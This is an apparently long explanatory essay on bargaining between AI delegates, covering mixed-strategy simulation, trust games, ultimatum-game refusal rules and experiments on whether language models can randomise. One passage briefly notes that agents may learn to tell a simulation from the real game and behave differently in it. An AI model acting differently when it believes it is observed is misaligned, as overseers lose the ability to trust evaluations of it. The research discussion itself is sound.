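With a simulation cost of 2, the payoffs give an equilibrium in which Bob sends the 88.2% robot 92% of the time and a robot that always defects 8% of the time. Alice simulates with probability 9/29, about 31%, and trusts fully if she finds the 88.2% robot. When she doesn't simulate, she gives partial trust.

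| Alice's options | What a simulation reveals | Alice earns | Bob earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full trust or none | The actual move | 17.6 | 20.0 |
| Full trust or none | Only the probabilities | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Full, partial or none | The actual move | 17.6 | 20.0 |
| Full, partial or none | Only the probabilities | 3.4 | 17.2 |

Partial trust makes a deal possible again, but the secret draw still reduces the joint gain from 37.6 to 20.7. Bob, who holds the secret, gets less than he would with predictable draws. Walking out is also still an equilibrium in all four rows, so none of these gains is assured.

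Partial trust works here because it gives Alice half the profit for a quarter of the risk. If it halved both, it would become worthless to her at the same 83.3% as full trust, and Bob would go down to that point as before. In a negotiation, a smaller first order helps only if it reduces the possible loss to the buyer's principal by a larger proportion than the possible gain.

The robot must also be unable to tell how far Alice trusts it. If it can tell, Bob programs it to defect whenever she trusts it partially and to cooperate 83.3% of the time when she trusts it fully. Partial trust then loses Alice 25 and full trust earns her 0, so she is no better off than before. Kovařík and colleagues prove this for a class of games. If the robot sees Alice's move before choosing its own, and never picks a reply when another would be better for both players, then mixed-strategy simulation adds no equilibrium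 that both players prefer to every equilibrium of the original game.

This is a problem in haggling, where a delegate normally sees the offer before it replies. A buyer's delegate that pays a tenth of the price in advance also reveals how far it trusts the seller's delegate. To benefit from partial trust, it would have to limit its exposure in a way the seller's delegate can't see, such as insurance it doesn't mention.

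### When Alice has another reason to look

Alice stops inspecting in the plain trust game because inspecting gives her no information she can profit from. She might keep inspecting if she needed to find out something else. Kovařík and colleagues show this with a game that combines trust and coordination.

Suppose that Alice and Bob's robot can each go to one of two markets, North or South, or stay at home. Staying at home earns 1, and if they go to different markets, both get 0. If they meet, they play a trust game in which Alice and Bob get 20 each if the robot cooperates, but Alice loses 99 and Bob gets 40 if it defects. Alice can also walk out after they meet, which gives her 10 in North or 9 in South and loses Bob 99. (The payoffs are from the paper, and the market names are added here.) Without simulation, both stay at home, because Bob foresees that the robot would defect, so Alice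 would walk out and he would lose 99.

With mixed-strategy simulation, Bob can again shade, to 109/119 (91.6%) in North and 108/119 (90.8%) in South, the levels at which Alice is just willing to trust. He then earns 21.7 in North and 21.8 in South. If a simulation costs 1, then in equilibrium Bob's robot goes to North eight times in nine and to South otherwise, and Alice usually simulates it to find out which. She earns about 8.9 and he earns 21.7, instead of the 1 each would otherwise have earned.

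Alice looks because she wants to know where to go, but the same look would also expose a thieving robot, and this keeps Bob from sending one. The probability of looking that makes Bob indifferent between the markets is 129/130. (The appendix of the paper gives 129/259, which does not leave him indifferent.)

Kovařík and colleagues warn that this equilibrium is fragile. If Bob randomises slightly too much, Alice starts to look every time, Bob responds by always choosing South, Alice no longer needs to look, and the equilibrium breaks down. The example is better evidence that secret draws and trust can coexist than that delegates would reach such an arrangement.

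### When a secret draw makes trust possible

In a different game, the password example from a 2023 paper by Kovařík and colleagues, cooperation fails unless the draw is secret. Alice proposes that she and Bob start a business that would earn them 100 each. Bob would keep his share in an account behind a four-letter password, which Alice could try to guess. If she guesses right, she ends up with 200 and Bob with −10. If she guesses wrong, she goes to prison and gets −999.

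There are 26⁴ = 456,976 possible passwords, so a random guess would almost never succeed. Because a wrong guess yields −999, even two equally likely passwords would be enough to deter Alice from guessing. Her expected payoff from a guess would be (200 − 999)/2, about −400, compared with the 100 she already has. But if she can foresee Bob's draw, he stays out of the business, since he would get −10 by joining and 0 by declining, and both miss out on the 100 they could have earned.

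In the later paper, Kovařík and colleagues combine this with partial trust. They let either player opt out of the partial-trust game at a heavy loss to both, and require Bob to put his profits behind a password at the end. If Alice can cheaply foresee draws, Bob nearly always opts out. If she can learn only probabilities, the equilibrium with partial trust survives. So making robots less predictable doesn't always make cooperation harder. Kovařík and colleagues also prove that deciding whether mixed-strategy simulation helps in an arbitrary game is NP-hard. No known method does this quickly for every large game, so there is little hope of a simple rule.

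Still, these examples suggest a rough guide. Alice loses nothing by not knowing Bob's password unless she means to rob him, and a supplier loses nothing by being unable to predict an audit unless it means to cheat. In the trust game, however, the secret draw decides whether Alice gets her money back. A principal whose delegate needs the other side's trust should therefore want the delegate to be predictable about paying and delivering, and to save its private randomness for audits and passwords. Schelling's country follows the same approach in its limited war.

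### From Alice and Bob to two copies

Two copies haggling over a bicycle differ from Alice and Bob's robot in several ways, most obviously because either copy can simulate the other. In the Alice and Bob model, only Alice can simulate the other side, and Bob's robot doesn't try to predict what she will do. If both sides can simulate, each has to predict a counterpart that may be predicting it, which raises problems that one-sided simulation doesn't.

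Alice also learns the exact probabilities, whereas a copy has to estimate them from repeated runs. If Alice had to estimate from 200 runs of a robot that cooperates 83.3% of the time, the standard error would be about 2.6 percentage points. She could easily mistake that robot for one that cooperates 80% of the time, against which she would lose 4 on average. It takes about 500 runs before the 3.3-point gap between them equals two standard errors. Bob might exploit the uncertainty by making his robot cooperate less often, or he might leave a margin so that it reliably passes. Kovařík and colleagues leave simulation by sampling to future work, so it is an open question which effect would be stronger.

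Alice also has to simulate the robot that Bob will actually use. The 2023 paper raises the possibility that Bob supplies fake source code, or changes the code after Alice has looked. If both robots run the same model, this problem is solved for the weights, but not for the instructions or the surrounding software. The robot must also behave in the simulation as it would in the real game, which becomes harder to ensure as AI agents get better at telling the two apart.

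For bargaining, the most important thing these games leave out is private information. Bob's robot has no reservation value to hide, so Alice knows everything relevant once she knows its strategy. A seller's delegate could know exactly how a copy randomises at each possible reservation value and still not know which value the copy has. These games don't show how much the copy's moves would reveal about that value. They also have no step in which one side proposes a price and the other can refuse it. With such a step, a delegate can randomise its refusals, and it may then want the other side to know the probability of refusal.

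## Refusing low offers with a known probability

The *ultimatum game* is the simplest negotiation with a proposal and a possible refusal. The proposer demands a share of a pie, and the responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. Suppose the pie is worth 100 and the responder's delegate considers 50 each fair.

If this delegate accepts anything above zero, a proposer that can predict it will demand 99. If it refuses everything below 50, greed doesn't pay, but a proposer that honestly believes its fair share is 51 gets no deal, and neither does the responder. An intermediate policy is to accept fair demands for certain and greedy ones only some of the time. If F is the proposer's fair share and d is its demand, the delegate accepts any d above F with a probability p a little below F/d. The proposer then expects

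p × d < (F/d) × d = F

so no greedy demand earns it as much as a fair one. With F at 50, the delegate has to accept a demand of 80 less than 62.5% of the time. At 60%, the proposer expects 48.

In the shipment audit, the supplier could know the odds without harming the buyer. Here the proposer must know them, because a risk of refusal can't deter a proposer that is unaware of it. The draw itself must still stay secret. A proposer that could predict it would demand 80 whenever the delegate was about to accept and 50 otherwise, earning 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 50 = 68 on average.

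### Where the rule comes from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and decision theory, first published the idea without probabilities in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), a post on the forum LessWrong. He considers agents that can read each other's source code but may disagree about what is fair. His principle is to accept a bargain worse than fair only if the other side also does worse than fair. An agent might settle for (100, 100), then (98, 99), then (96, 98), with its own payoff listed first. Each step down also lowers the other side's payoff, so that side gains nothing by exaggerating its idea of fairness.

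A commenter below the post turned this into odds. In the comment's example, a fair deal gives both agents 12, the other agent insists on 13 for itself and 11 for you, and failure leaves each with 8. If you accept 80% of the time, the other agent expects 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12, the same as from the fair deal. More generally, if the proposer gets w when the talks fail, the responder has to keep p below

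(F − w)/(d − w)

which is F/d when w is 0. A proposer with a good alternative loses less from a refusal, so the responder has to refuse it more often.

At exactly 80%, the other agent expects to gain as much from a greedy offer as from a fair one. Arbital's *Ultimatum Game*, a wiki page that reports a later suggestion by Yudkowsky, adds a small margin. If the proposer demands d > 50 from a pie of 100, the responder accepts with probability p = (50/d)^1.01. The proposer then gets 50 × (50/d)^0.01 on average, slightly less than the 50 from a fair split.

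| Demand | Probability of acceptance | Proposer expects | Responder expects | Lost to refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| 60 | 83.2% | 49.9 | 33.3 | 16.8 |
| 80 | 62.2% | 49.8 | 12.4 | 37.8 |
| 99 | 50.2% | 49.7 | 0.5 | 49.8 |

A greedy demand barely lowers the proposer's expected payoff here, and the responder bears nearly all the loss. The margin is also too small to detect for a proposer that has to estimate the odds of acceptance by simulation. After 200 runs, a copy still can't tell 62.2% from 65%, at which a demand of 80 would be worthwhile.

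A thin margin is even riskier when some responders accept low offers more often than others. Arbital gives an example in which most responders accept a demand of 70 with probability 70%, so the demand earns the proposer 49 on average. If more than one responder in fourteen is a "dove" that accepts it 90% of the time, demanding 70 from everyone earns more than demanding 50. If the other responders instead accept with the formula's probability for that demand, 71.2%, about one dove in eighty responders is enough. Among copies, a dove could be a delegate whose principal has told it that the bicycle must be sold today.

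People seem to refuse low offers more often than is needed to make an equal split the proposer's better choice. In one experiment that Arbital cites, responders accepted 96% of equal splits, 79% of offers of 40% and 45% of offers of 30%. Demanding 70% of the money therefore earned about 31% of it on average, well below the 48% earned by offering an equal split. But participants who scored high on a test of reflective thinking appear to have accepted 92% of offers of 40%, so demanding 60% from them earned more than demanding 50%.

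### When both sides are sincere

Suppose the proposer demands 60 of 100 because it believes that 60 is fair, and the responder's delegate accepts with probability 82%. On average, the proposer gets 49.2, the responder gets 32.8, and refusals destroy 18. Refusing outright would have destroyed all 100. Still, the rule penalises an honest difference of opinion as heavily as an attempt at exploitation, because the responder can't tell the two apart.

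Both sides can refuse low offers in this way. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) formalizes Yudkowsky's principle and gives an example in which two players would each get 1 by cooperating fully. Each player thinks it deserves 1.1 and the other deserves 0.8. For every unit a player falls short of 1.1, it wants the other to get 0.1 less than 0.8. If both end up with a payoff of u, then u = 0.8 − 0.1 × (1.1 − u), so u is about 0.77. Each gets slightly less than the 0.8 it would have had by accepting the other's idea of fairness.

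Sincere disagreement is common among people. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* describes ultimatum experiments in which almost half of a group of Kenyan farmers rejected offers of 30%, and their attitudes to fairness seemed to differ from those of the other group tested. The source of the money matters too. *If you've earned it, you deserve it* reports a small study in which participants built a Lego model or sorted screws to earn the money they would split. Proposers then offered, and responders accepted, significantly smaller shares than is usual when the money is a windfall.

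### Do copies agree on what is fair?

Two copies that know the same facts would probably work out the same fair split. One would propose it and the other would accept it with certainty, so they would lose nothing to refusals.

This similarity matters for the main objection to the rule. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), Anthony DiGiovanni argues that demanding a fair share and refusing unfair demands in proportion to their unfairness solves bargaining only if nearly all capable agents reason so similarly that one agent's choice of this policy implies the same choice by the others, or if counterparts reliably choose their best reply to it. He finds neither condition plausible for advanced AI systems in general. Copies come closer to the required similarity than other pairs do, but DiGiovanni also points out that agents with the same decision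 theory can model a problem differently and attend to different evidence. Private instructions can make copies differ in these ways.

Suppose the seller's instructions include the 20 she spent on repairs before putting the bicycle up for sale, but the buyer's instructions don't. Her delegate calculates a fair price of 60, which gives her the 20 back first and then half of the remaining 80. His delegate calculates a fair price of 50. Although the delegates apply the same principle, they again lose 18 on average.

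The seller's delegate can mention the repairs. If the buyer's delegate believes the claim, it may well agree that 60 is fair, since it would have reasoned the same way in the seller's place. Copies may settle such disagreements more easily than strangers would, but this also makes inventing repairs profitable.

Reasoning alike can even cause copies to clash. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. If each can check the other's commitment only after a delay, both may lock in 60% before finding out that the other has done the same. A promise to back down if this happens might not help, because the other side could exploit it by demanding more. If one copy concludes that it is wise to commit early to 60%, the other does too. Economists call this kind of simultaneous claim the demand game,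 and its equilibria with random demands waste some of the surplus. A copy that knows its counterpart is in exactly the same position can predict that both will demand 60% if it does, and settle for 50%. It can't be sure of this if their instructions differ.

### A refusal that hurts the responder

Suppose the proposer has already demanded 80. The responder's delegate can accept and get 20, or follow the rule and get 12 on average. Refusing now can only hurt its principal, so a delegate that reconsiders will accept. A copy that predicts this will demand 80 every time.

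Arbital treats the problem as a disagreement between theories of rational choice. Under causal decision theory, which judges an act by its future effects, the responder accepts any positive amount. Under logical decision theory, the responder takes into account that the proposer may already have worked out how it responds to each demand, so a policy of refusing low offers can gain more through better offers than it loses through refusals. According to Arbital, nobody has derived a formal solution to the case where both players reason like this. The practical problem is simpler to solve because an agent that follows causal decision theory can still make conditional commitments in advance, as DiGiovanni points out about cooperation between programs. A model that aims for 60% by itself may miss, so a principal could put the acceptance probabilities into the code around the model and have a randomiser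 tool make the draw, which would leave the model no chance to reconsider.

Another option is to change what the delegate wants. A commenter on *A case for fairness enforcing irrational behavior* suggests that fairness might belong in an agent's utility function instead of its strategy, so that the agent would prefer to refuse a bad enough offer. But a fixed dislike of unfairness produces a threshold. Offered the 20 in an 80–20 split, the delegate always accepts if it counts the unfairness as a loss of 15, always refuses if it counts it as 25, and is willing to randomise only if it counts it as exactly 20. Changing the utility function therefore solves the commitment problem but brings back outright refusal, so the whole pie is lost when two honest delegates disagree.

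The proposer also has to believe that the commitment is real. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, designed programs that read each other's source code and use mathematical proof to decide whether to cooperate. These programs can cooperate without being identical, and never cooperate with an opponent that defects. Language models are far too complicated for such proofs today. A copy can use simulations to check that the model follows such a rule when told to, but not that the other delegate's instructions contain the rule. A principal can therefore bluff by announcing the rule and privately telling its delegate to accept every offer. To be believed, the principal would have to let the other side inspect the code that makes the decision.

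Some proposers may ignore the responder's policy. DiGiovanni notes that the responder fixes its policy without regard to the proposer's so that nobody can exploit it, and that the proposer can reason in the same way and commit to a high demand. If the proposer commits to demanding 80 and the responder still accepts with 60% probability, the proposer expects only 2 less than it would get from a fair demand, while the responder expects 38 less. A proposer that thinks some responders will give in therefore risks little by committing.

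### What happens after a refusal

So far the game has ended with the first refusal, but real haggling rarely does. If the seller's delegate can demand 80 twice, and the buyer's delegate makes a fresh draw each time with a 60% chance of accepting, the chance of a deal rises to 1 − 0.4² = 84% and the seller's delegate's expected payoff rises to 67.2. With three tries, these figures are 93.6% and 74.9.

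The buyer's delegate could instead make one draw at the start and keep to it. It picks a secret number r between 0 and 1 and accepts a demand d above 50 whenever r is below 50/d, so repeating the same demand achieves nothing. But the number fixes the highest demand that the delegate will accept, which is 50/r, or the whole pie if r is below 0.5. The seller's delegate can find that point by starting just below 100 and coming down in small steps. Half the time it gets almost everything, and on average it gets

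½ × 100 + ∫ 50/r dr (from 0.5 to 1) = 50 + 50 ln 2 ≈ 84.7

which is more than it would get from three tries against fresh draws. Every negotiation ends in a deal, but the buyer keeps only about 15.

If the buyer's delegate refuses every greedy demand after its first refusal but still accepts a fair one, the seller's delegate can open at 80 and fall back to 50 if that fails, which again earns it 68. Because a fair deal is always available after a refusal, w equals F, so the highest safe probability of accepting a greedy demand, (F − w)/(d − w), is zero.

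A delegate that expects better offers should therefore refuse every greedy demand before the last and apply the acceptance probabilities only to that one. But it may struggle to tell which demand is the last. The seller's delegate can call any offer final and still have a good reason to return with a better one, for example if another buyer has dropped out. The buyer's delegate loses good deals if it refuses to reopen the talks, but if it is willing to, the seller's delegate loses less by opening high.

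A seller may also make its next offer to a different buyer. Yudkowsky warns that a worse deal doesn't deter anyone who can get the same offer elsewhere. If many buyers use the same model with the same acceptance rule, a seller can demand 80 from one and try the next if refused, and two buyers again give it an 84% chance of acceptance. Each buyer's delegate would have to include the other buyers in its estimate of w and refuse more often as their number grows.

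### Half of what?

The rule also requires the responder to know how greedy a demand is. This is easy when the two sides are splitting a known total of 100, but much harder when a contract has ten terms. *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky, 2022) models a responder that sees the other side's claim only imperfectly and then accepts or contests it. In the model, conflict sometimes occurs even though both sides know each other's preferences, and it is more likely when observation is noisier. If the game is repeated, the responder can deter aggressive claims when the claimant also sees the signal the responder reacts to, but deterrence may be impossible when the signal is private. A delegate that refuses a contract might therefore benefit from telling the other side how unfair it judged the terms to be.

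Private values cause a more basic problem, because either side can misstate them to change what looks fair. Suppose both delegates in the 100/60 sale accept an even split as fair. A buyer whose value is 100 could claim it is 60 and offer 30. That is half the stated value, so the seller's delegate accepts for certain and the buyer keeps 70. According to Arbital, Stuart Armstrong proved that any bargaining solution either allows some waste or gives agents an incentive to lie about their utility functions.

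The seller's delegate can likewise randomize its response to the value a buyer claims. For example, it might sell for 50 to anyone who admits to a value of 100, and accept 30 with a probability of 70% from anyone who claims 60. A buyer whose value is 100 then expects 0.7 × 70 = 49 from lying and gets 50 from honesty. But three in ten trades with buyers whose value really is 60 fail, although those buyers have told the truth and offered a fair price.

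## Whether temperature sampling gives a delegate usable randomness

A seller's delegate may be supposed to accept an offer of 30 with 70% probability, so that buyers have no reason to understate their values. For this to work, it has to actually refuse such offers about three times in ten. The simplest approach is to write the odds into its instructions and rely on temperature sampling for the randomness.

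### Random tokens and random moves

Temperature acts on the scores that a model gives to possible next tokens. Suppose the delegate answers with a single token, "accept" or "refuse", and its favourite scores higher by g. The softmax formula makes the favourite e^(g/T) times as likely as the other answer, so it comes up with probability p only if

T = g / ln(p/(1 − p))

For a 70% chance, the natural logarithm of the odds is about 0.85. A gap of 0.85 between the two answers' logits gives those odds at a temperature of 1, but a gap of 14 needs a temperature of about 17. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, measured gaps from 3.75 to more than 16 when they asked GPT-4o to choose between options with stated odds. GPT-4o's interface accepts temperatures up to 2, and at that setting a gap of 14 produces the less favoured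 answer about once in 1,100 tries.

Temperature also never reverses a preference. A delegate that leans towards accepting will accept more than half the time at every setting, so no temperature makes it accept 40% of the time. And because how strongly it leans changes with the offer and the wording, a temperature that gives the right odds for one offer won't give them for the next.

Most replies are longer than one token, so much of the randomness goes into the phrasing. "I could do $65" and "How about $65?" are the same offer. If a delegate always offers $65 but has eight equally likely ways to phrase it, the three bits of randomness in its text don't make its price any less predictable.

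If the delegate reasons before it answers, temperature varies the reasoning too, but all the variants may lead to the same decision. Once the reasoning is written, only one answer is likely. Sampling noise can still change the move when the arguments are nearly balanced, because a chance phrase early in the reasoning may tip the decision. But the odds then depend on incidental details of the prompt, and the principal hasn't chosen them.

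### Stated odds and actual choices

Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to choose A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%, and ran the request 200 times at a temperature of 1. It chose A every time. When they swapped the odds, it switched to B, so the instruction was affecting its choices. It could also describe the odds accurately. On a scale from 0 (a perfect match with the target odds) to 1 (a complete mismatch), its descriptions scored 0.03 on average and its choices 0.52.

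A model asked to think of a random number may strongly favor one value. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random integer from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of calls, and when they ruled out 42, it answered 37 in 52%. A delegate that chose a number this way and accepted whenever it was 70 or less would accept at least 78% of the time, instead of the 70% that a uniform draw would give.

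*Failure to Mix* (Yang and Zhang, 2025) found the same pattern in eight models newer than GPT-4o. When asked to answer 1 with probability 45% and 0 otherwise, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 1 in 2 of 100 calls. Raising the temperature to the maximum of 2 made essentially no difference. As the requested probability passed 50%, the models switched from almost always answering 0 to almost always answering 1.

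Arbital's rule for refusing greedy demands accepts a demand for 80 out of 100 with probability 62%, and a demand for 90 with probability 55%. A delegate that follows the rule but turns every probability above one half into a certainty would accept both demands every time, so a proposer that knows the model does this could demand 90 and get it.

The training that turns a raw language model into an assistant seems to make this worse. Jang and colleagues followed one model family, OLMo-2, through its training. The raw model's mismatch score was 0.24, and it rose to 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44 over the three later stages. In another family, Qwen2.5, further training on ordinary text did not worsen the mismatch. Raw models aren't reliable randomisers either, and a principal could hardly use one as a delegate because it hasn't been trained to follow instructions.

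### Opponents that know the odds

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, measured how much a simple opponent could gain from this predictability. The opponent was a program that saw a model's probabilities for its next move, but not the move itself, and played whatever beat the most likely move. In rock-paper-scissors, the base version of Llama 3.1 70B lost 15 percentage points more rounds than it won, and Meta's assistant version lost 50 points more. A player that chose each move with equal probability would, on average, have won as often as it lost.

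They also had the models hide in one of seven places while the program searched one. A model hiding at random would be found 14% of the time. The assistant version was found 69% of the time, and the raw version about 25%. In rock-paper-scissors, the assistant versions became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss. A copy has the same weights, so it could compute the probability of each choice if it could reconstruct the prompt. In these games, the prompt was little more than the rules and a history that both players had seen.

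*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) reports experiments in which copies of the same model played matching pennies against each other. In this game, one player wins if both choose the same side of a coin, and the other wins if they differ. The prompt stated that the equilibrium was a 50:50 mix. At a temperature of 0, three of the four models alternated between heads and tails in step with their copies. The matching player won all 50 rounds with Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, and 46 with Qwen2.5-32B. The losing copy never broke the pattern, even though it saw the whole history.

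Each player chose heads half the time, so their play would have looked perfect in a test that only counted choices. A temperature of 0 leaves no randomness, but even at 0.7 the larger models came close to 50:50 mainly by alternating often.

### Asymmetric matching pennies

A player can fail at a mixed strategy by picking the wrong odds or by not carrying out the right ones. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested the two steps separately. For the first, Foster used asymmetric matching pennies, a game from a 2001 experiment by the economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt. Row wants to match and Column wants to mismatch. The prizes, with Row's first, are multiples of a base prize of $10, $100 or $1,000:

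| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | k, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Row plays Bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

If Row plays Top with probability t, Column expects t + 2(1 − t) from Left and 2t + (1 − t) from Right. These are equal when t = 1/2. If Column plays Left with probability l, Row expects kl + (1 − l) from Top and l + 2(1 − l) from Bottom, which are equal when l = 1/k. In equilibrium, Row therefore plays Top half the time whatever k is, and Column plays Left half the time at k = 2, a quarter at k = 4 and an eighth at k = 8.

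A bigger prize for Row should change only Column's behaviour. Row will be tempted to go for the prize, but if Column foresees this, Column will play Right and get 2 every time instead of the equilibrium average of 1.5.

Foster tested three models with public weights (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and three commercial ones (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash). The prompt listed both players' hypothetical earnings, labelled the actions with neutral letters and did not mention randomisation. Foster varied the letters and their order in twelve ways and started a new conversation for every decision.

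After reasoning, all six models favored the action with the large prize. As Row at k = 8, they chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies, while equilibrium requires 50%. Goeree and Holt's human subjects did the same 96% of the time.

In the sample of replies that Foster read in full, all 16 from Gemma and all 12 from Qwen3.8 worked out the equilibrium mix and then argued for a single action. In one reply, Gemma wrote that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, continued "But since I have to pick one", and chose Top. When playing as Column, several models chose Right because the equilibrium gives it the larger weight. Yang and Zhang found the same jump from "more likely" to "always".

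A more realistic story can lead a model to ignore the odds altogether. Yang and Zhang recast a game of this kind as a start-up choosing between a luxury and an affordable product, while a larger rival tries to match its choice. In a sample reply, Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned that the rival would expect the affordable product, which had the bigger payoff, and therefore chose luxury. A copy playing the rival could follow the same reasoning and choose luxury too.

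A delegate's choices can also be predictable even when their average looks random. At k = 2, Gemma as Row chose whichever action the prompt listed first in all 1,440 replies. Half the prompts listed Top first, so Gemma chose Top exactly 50% of the time, but an opponent that knew the order could have predicted every move.

Foster's second task had no opponent or prizes. The prompt told the model to choose one of two letters with a stated probability between 1% and 99%. When the odds were unequal, Qwen3.8 and Gemma chose the likelier letter after reasoning in all 3,840 of their replies. Haiku and Gemini also did so every time, and Luna did so in all but 6 of 960 replies.

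The models did somewhat better when told to choose evenly. In the shipment audit, the buyer's delegate deters cheating as long as each shipment has at least a 25% chance of inspection. Haiku picked the letter named in the instruction 67% of the time when the prompt listed it first and 58% when it came second. Gemini picked it 35% and 67% of the time. At these average rates, both would still deter a cheating supplier. The other four models picked it more than 75% of the time in at least one order (Gemma reached 95%), which would leave one shipment with less than a 25% chance of inspection. A copy on the supplier's side that knew the order could profitably pad that shipment.

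### Reasoning, temperature and memory

Reasoning made the choices more deterministic. When Nemotron answered immediately, it chose the less likely letter in 1,450 of the 3,840 replies where the odds were unequal, though largely because it favoured the letter named in the instruction whatever its probability. After reasoning, it chose the less likely letter in 46. With reasoning, Qwen3.8's average error over the nine stated probabilities rose from 9.1 to 18.4 percentage points.

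Foster varied the temperature only for the three models with public weights, and only with reasoning off. The table compares the lowest setting, 0.25, with the highest that still gave at least 95% valid replies, which was 1.25 for Qwen3.8, 1.5 for Gemma and 1 for Nemotron.

| Model | Less common action in the game | Left as Column at k = 8 (equilibrium 12.5%) | Average error with stated odds |
|---|---|---|---|
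| Qwen3.8 | 9.3% → 31.4% | 57.2% → 54.2% | 17.6 → 9.5 points |
| Gemma | 1.5% → 6.9% | 28.1% → 31.7% | 18.2 → 18.0 points |
| Nemotron | 18.4% → 36.1% | 59.2% → 53.7% | 36.7 → 29.8 points |

A higher temperature makes each choice less certain, but it moves the probabilities towards one half regardless of the equilibrium. This works for Row, whose equilibrium probability is one half. For Column at k = 8, it moved Gemma away from the equilibrium probability and left the other two models far above it.

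Higher temperatures also produce invalid replies. At a temperature of 1.5, almost 15% of Qwen3.8's answers in the game were invalid, and at 2, 13% of Gemma's were. Some were in the wrong format, and others ran until they hit the length limit. In a negotiation, a delegate might similarly garble a price.

Few studies have directly measured how temperature affects bargaining, and they are fairly old. *Game-theoretic LLM* (2024) compared GPT-4o at temperatures of 0 and 1, reported that negotiation performance was highly sensitive to the setting, and used 1 for its main runs between unaided models. *How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?* (2024) tried six settings from 0 to 1 in eight games. In Divide the Dollar, where players claim shares of a fixed sum, the score stayed between 67.0 and 72.8 with no clear trend, while in a public goods game it rose from 15.3 to 41.2. These scores reflect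 every effect of temperature on a model's play, so a principal can't use them to determine whether a delegate became harder to predict.

Seeing its own past choices might let a model correct its errors. Foster had each model make ten choices in a row with its earlier ones in view. When told to choose evenly between two letters, five of the six models chose one letter 49% to 55% of the time, but they switched letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions, compared with the half expected from independent draws. All 48 of Gemma's sequences contained exactly five of each letter, while only about a quarter of ten-flip sequences from a fair coin would split evenly. When told to choose a letter with probability one third, Gemma also filled a quota, choosing it exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences.

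Yang and Zhang saw similar corrections within a single reply. Asked for two answers, each with a 49% chance of being 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always gave 0 first and then 1.

Alternating between accepting and refusing would be expensive for a delegate that handles many small sales. Suppose the delegate remembers its decisions and is meant to accept demands of 80 half the time. If its decisions are independent draws, a proposer earns 40 on average from demanding 80, and does better with a fair demand of 50. If the delegate alternates, a proposer who has tracked its past decisions can demand 80 when an acceptance is due and 50 when a refusal is due, and earn 65 on average.

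### Supplying a random number

Foster then offered the models a randomiser tool that returned a number between 0 and 1. In the task with stated odds, this nearly solved the problem. All six models used the tool in almost every decision, and their average errors fell from 15.5–18.7 points to 0.9–3.0. Even a perfect randomiser would have an error of 1.3 points by chance at the sample size used for the public-weight models, and 2.5 at the smaller one used for the commercial models.

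In the game, the models had to decide for themselves whether to randomise, and results varied widely. These are the figures for Row at k = 8, with reasoning on:

| Model | Used the tool | Chose Top, without → with tool | Two copies agree, without → with tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98% | 95.0% → 55.0% | 90% → 52% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 92% | 96.9% → 52.8% | 94% → 50% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 80% | 97.5% → 58.3% | 95% → 52% |
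| Qwen3.8 27B | 55% | 99.4% → 73.7% | 99% → 61% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38% | 98.9% → 78.1% | 98% → 66% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1% | 99.7% → 99.0% | 99% → 98% |

The last column gives the share of cases in which two separate replies to the same prompt chose the same action, which directly measures how well a delegate could predict its twin by simulating it once. Without the tool, a delegate that ran itself once with Row's prompt would have predicted Row's move at least 90% of the time. With the tool, it would have done little better than a coin toss against Haiku, Nemotron or Luna, but would still have predicted Gemma almost perfectly.

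Gemma could use the tool, since it drew a number in 98% of its decisions at k = 2, where neither action looked better, but it stopped when the prize for Top grew. Gemini and Qwen3.8 also used the tool less as the prize rose, even though randomness would have protected the models most when the prize was larger.

*Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (Yang, 2025) had already separated the decision to randomise from the ability to do it. In Yang's game, each player has seven horses of different speeds and races each one once. The faster horse wins the round. In equilibrium, players choose among their remaining horses with equal probability. Before every round, the system privately gave each model a horse chosen at random in this way, which the model could use or ignore.

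The two weaker models, Doubao 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 mini, kept to their own schemes whatever the prompt. Three stronger models, including GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, followed the random picks mainly when the prompt told them that choosing evenly at random was the equilibrium, and even then they tended to stop randomising against weak opponents to exploit them. Each pair played only ten tournaments, so the differences between individual models are uncertain. But Yang and Foster both found models that could have randomised and did not, and in both experiments stating the odds explicitly helped.

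### What an opponent can still gain

Foster used a split-sample test to find out how much an opponent could gain from the remaining patterns. For each version of the prompt, Foster randomly divided the model's replies into two halves, found the single action that would have earned an opponent the most against the first half, and calculated what that action earned against the second. The gain is the amount by which those second-half earnings exceed the opponent's equilibrium payoff.

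The split prevents hindsight from inflating the result. If a perfect randomiser happens to choose Top in six replies out of ten, playing against Top looks advantageous on those ten replies but gains nothing extra, on average, on fresh ones.

| Model | Opponent's gain without the tool | Opponent's gain with the tool | 95% interval with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.8% | −1.5% | −7.3% to 4.3% |
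| GPT-6 Luna | 23.6% | 3.7% | −1.9% to 9.3% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 21.5% | 3.9% | 2.1% to 5.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.9% | 6.6% | 4.0% to 9.2% |
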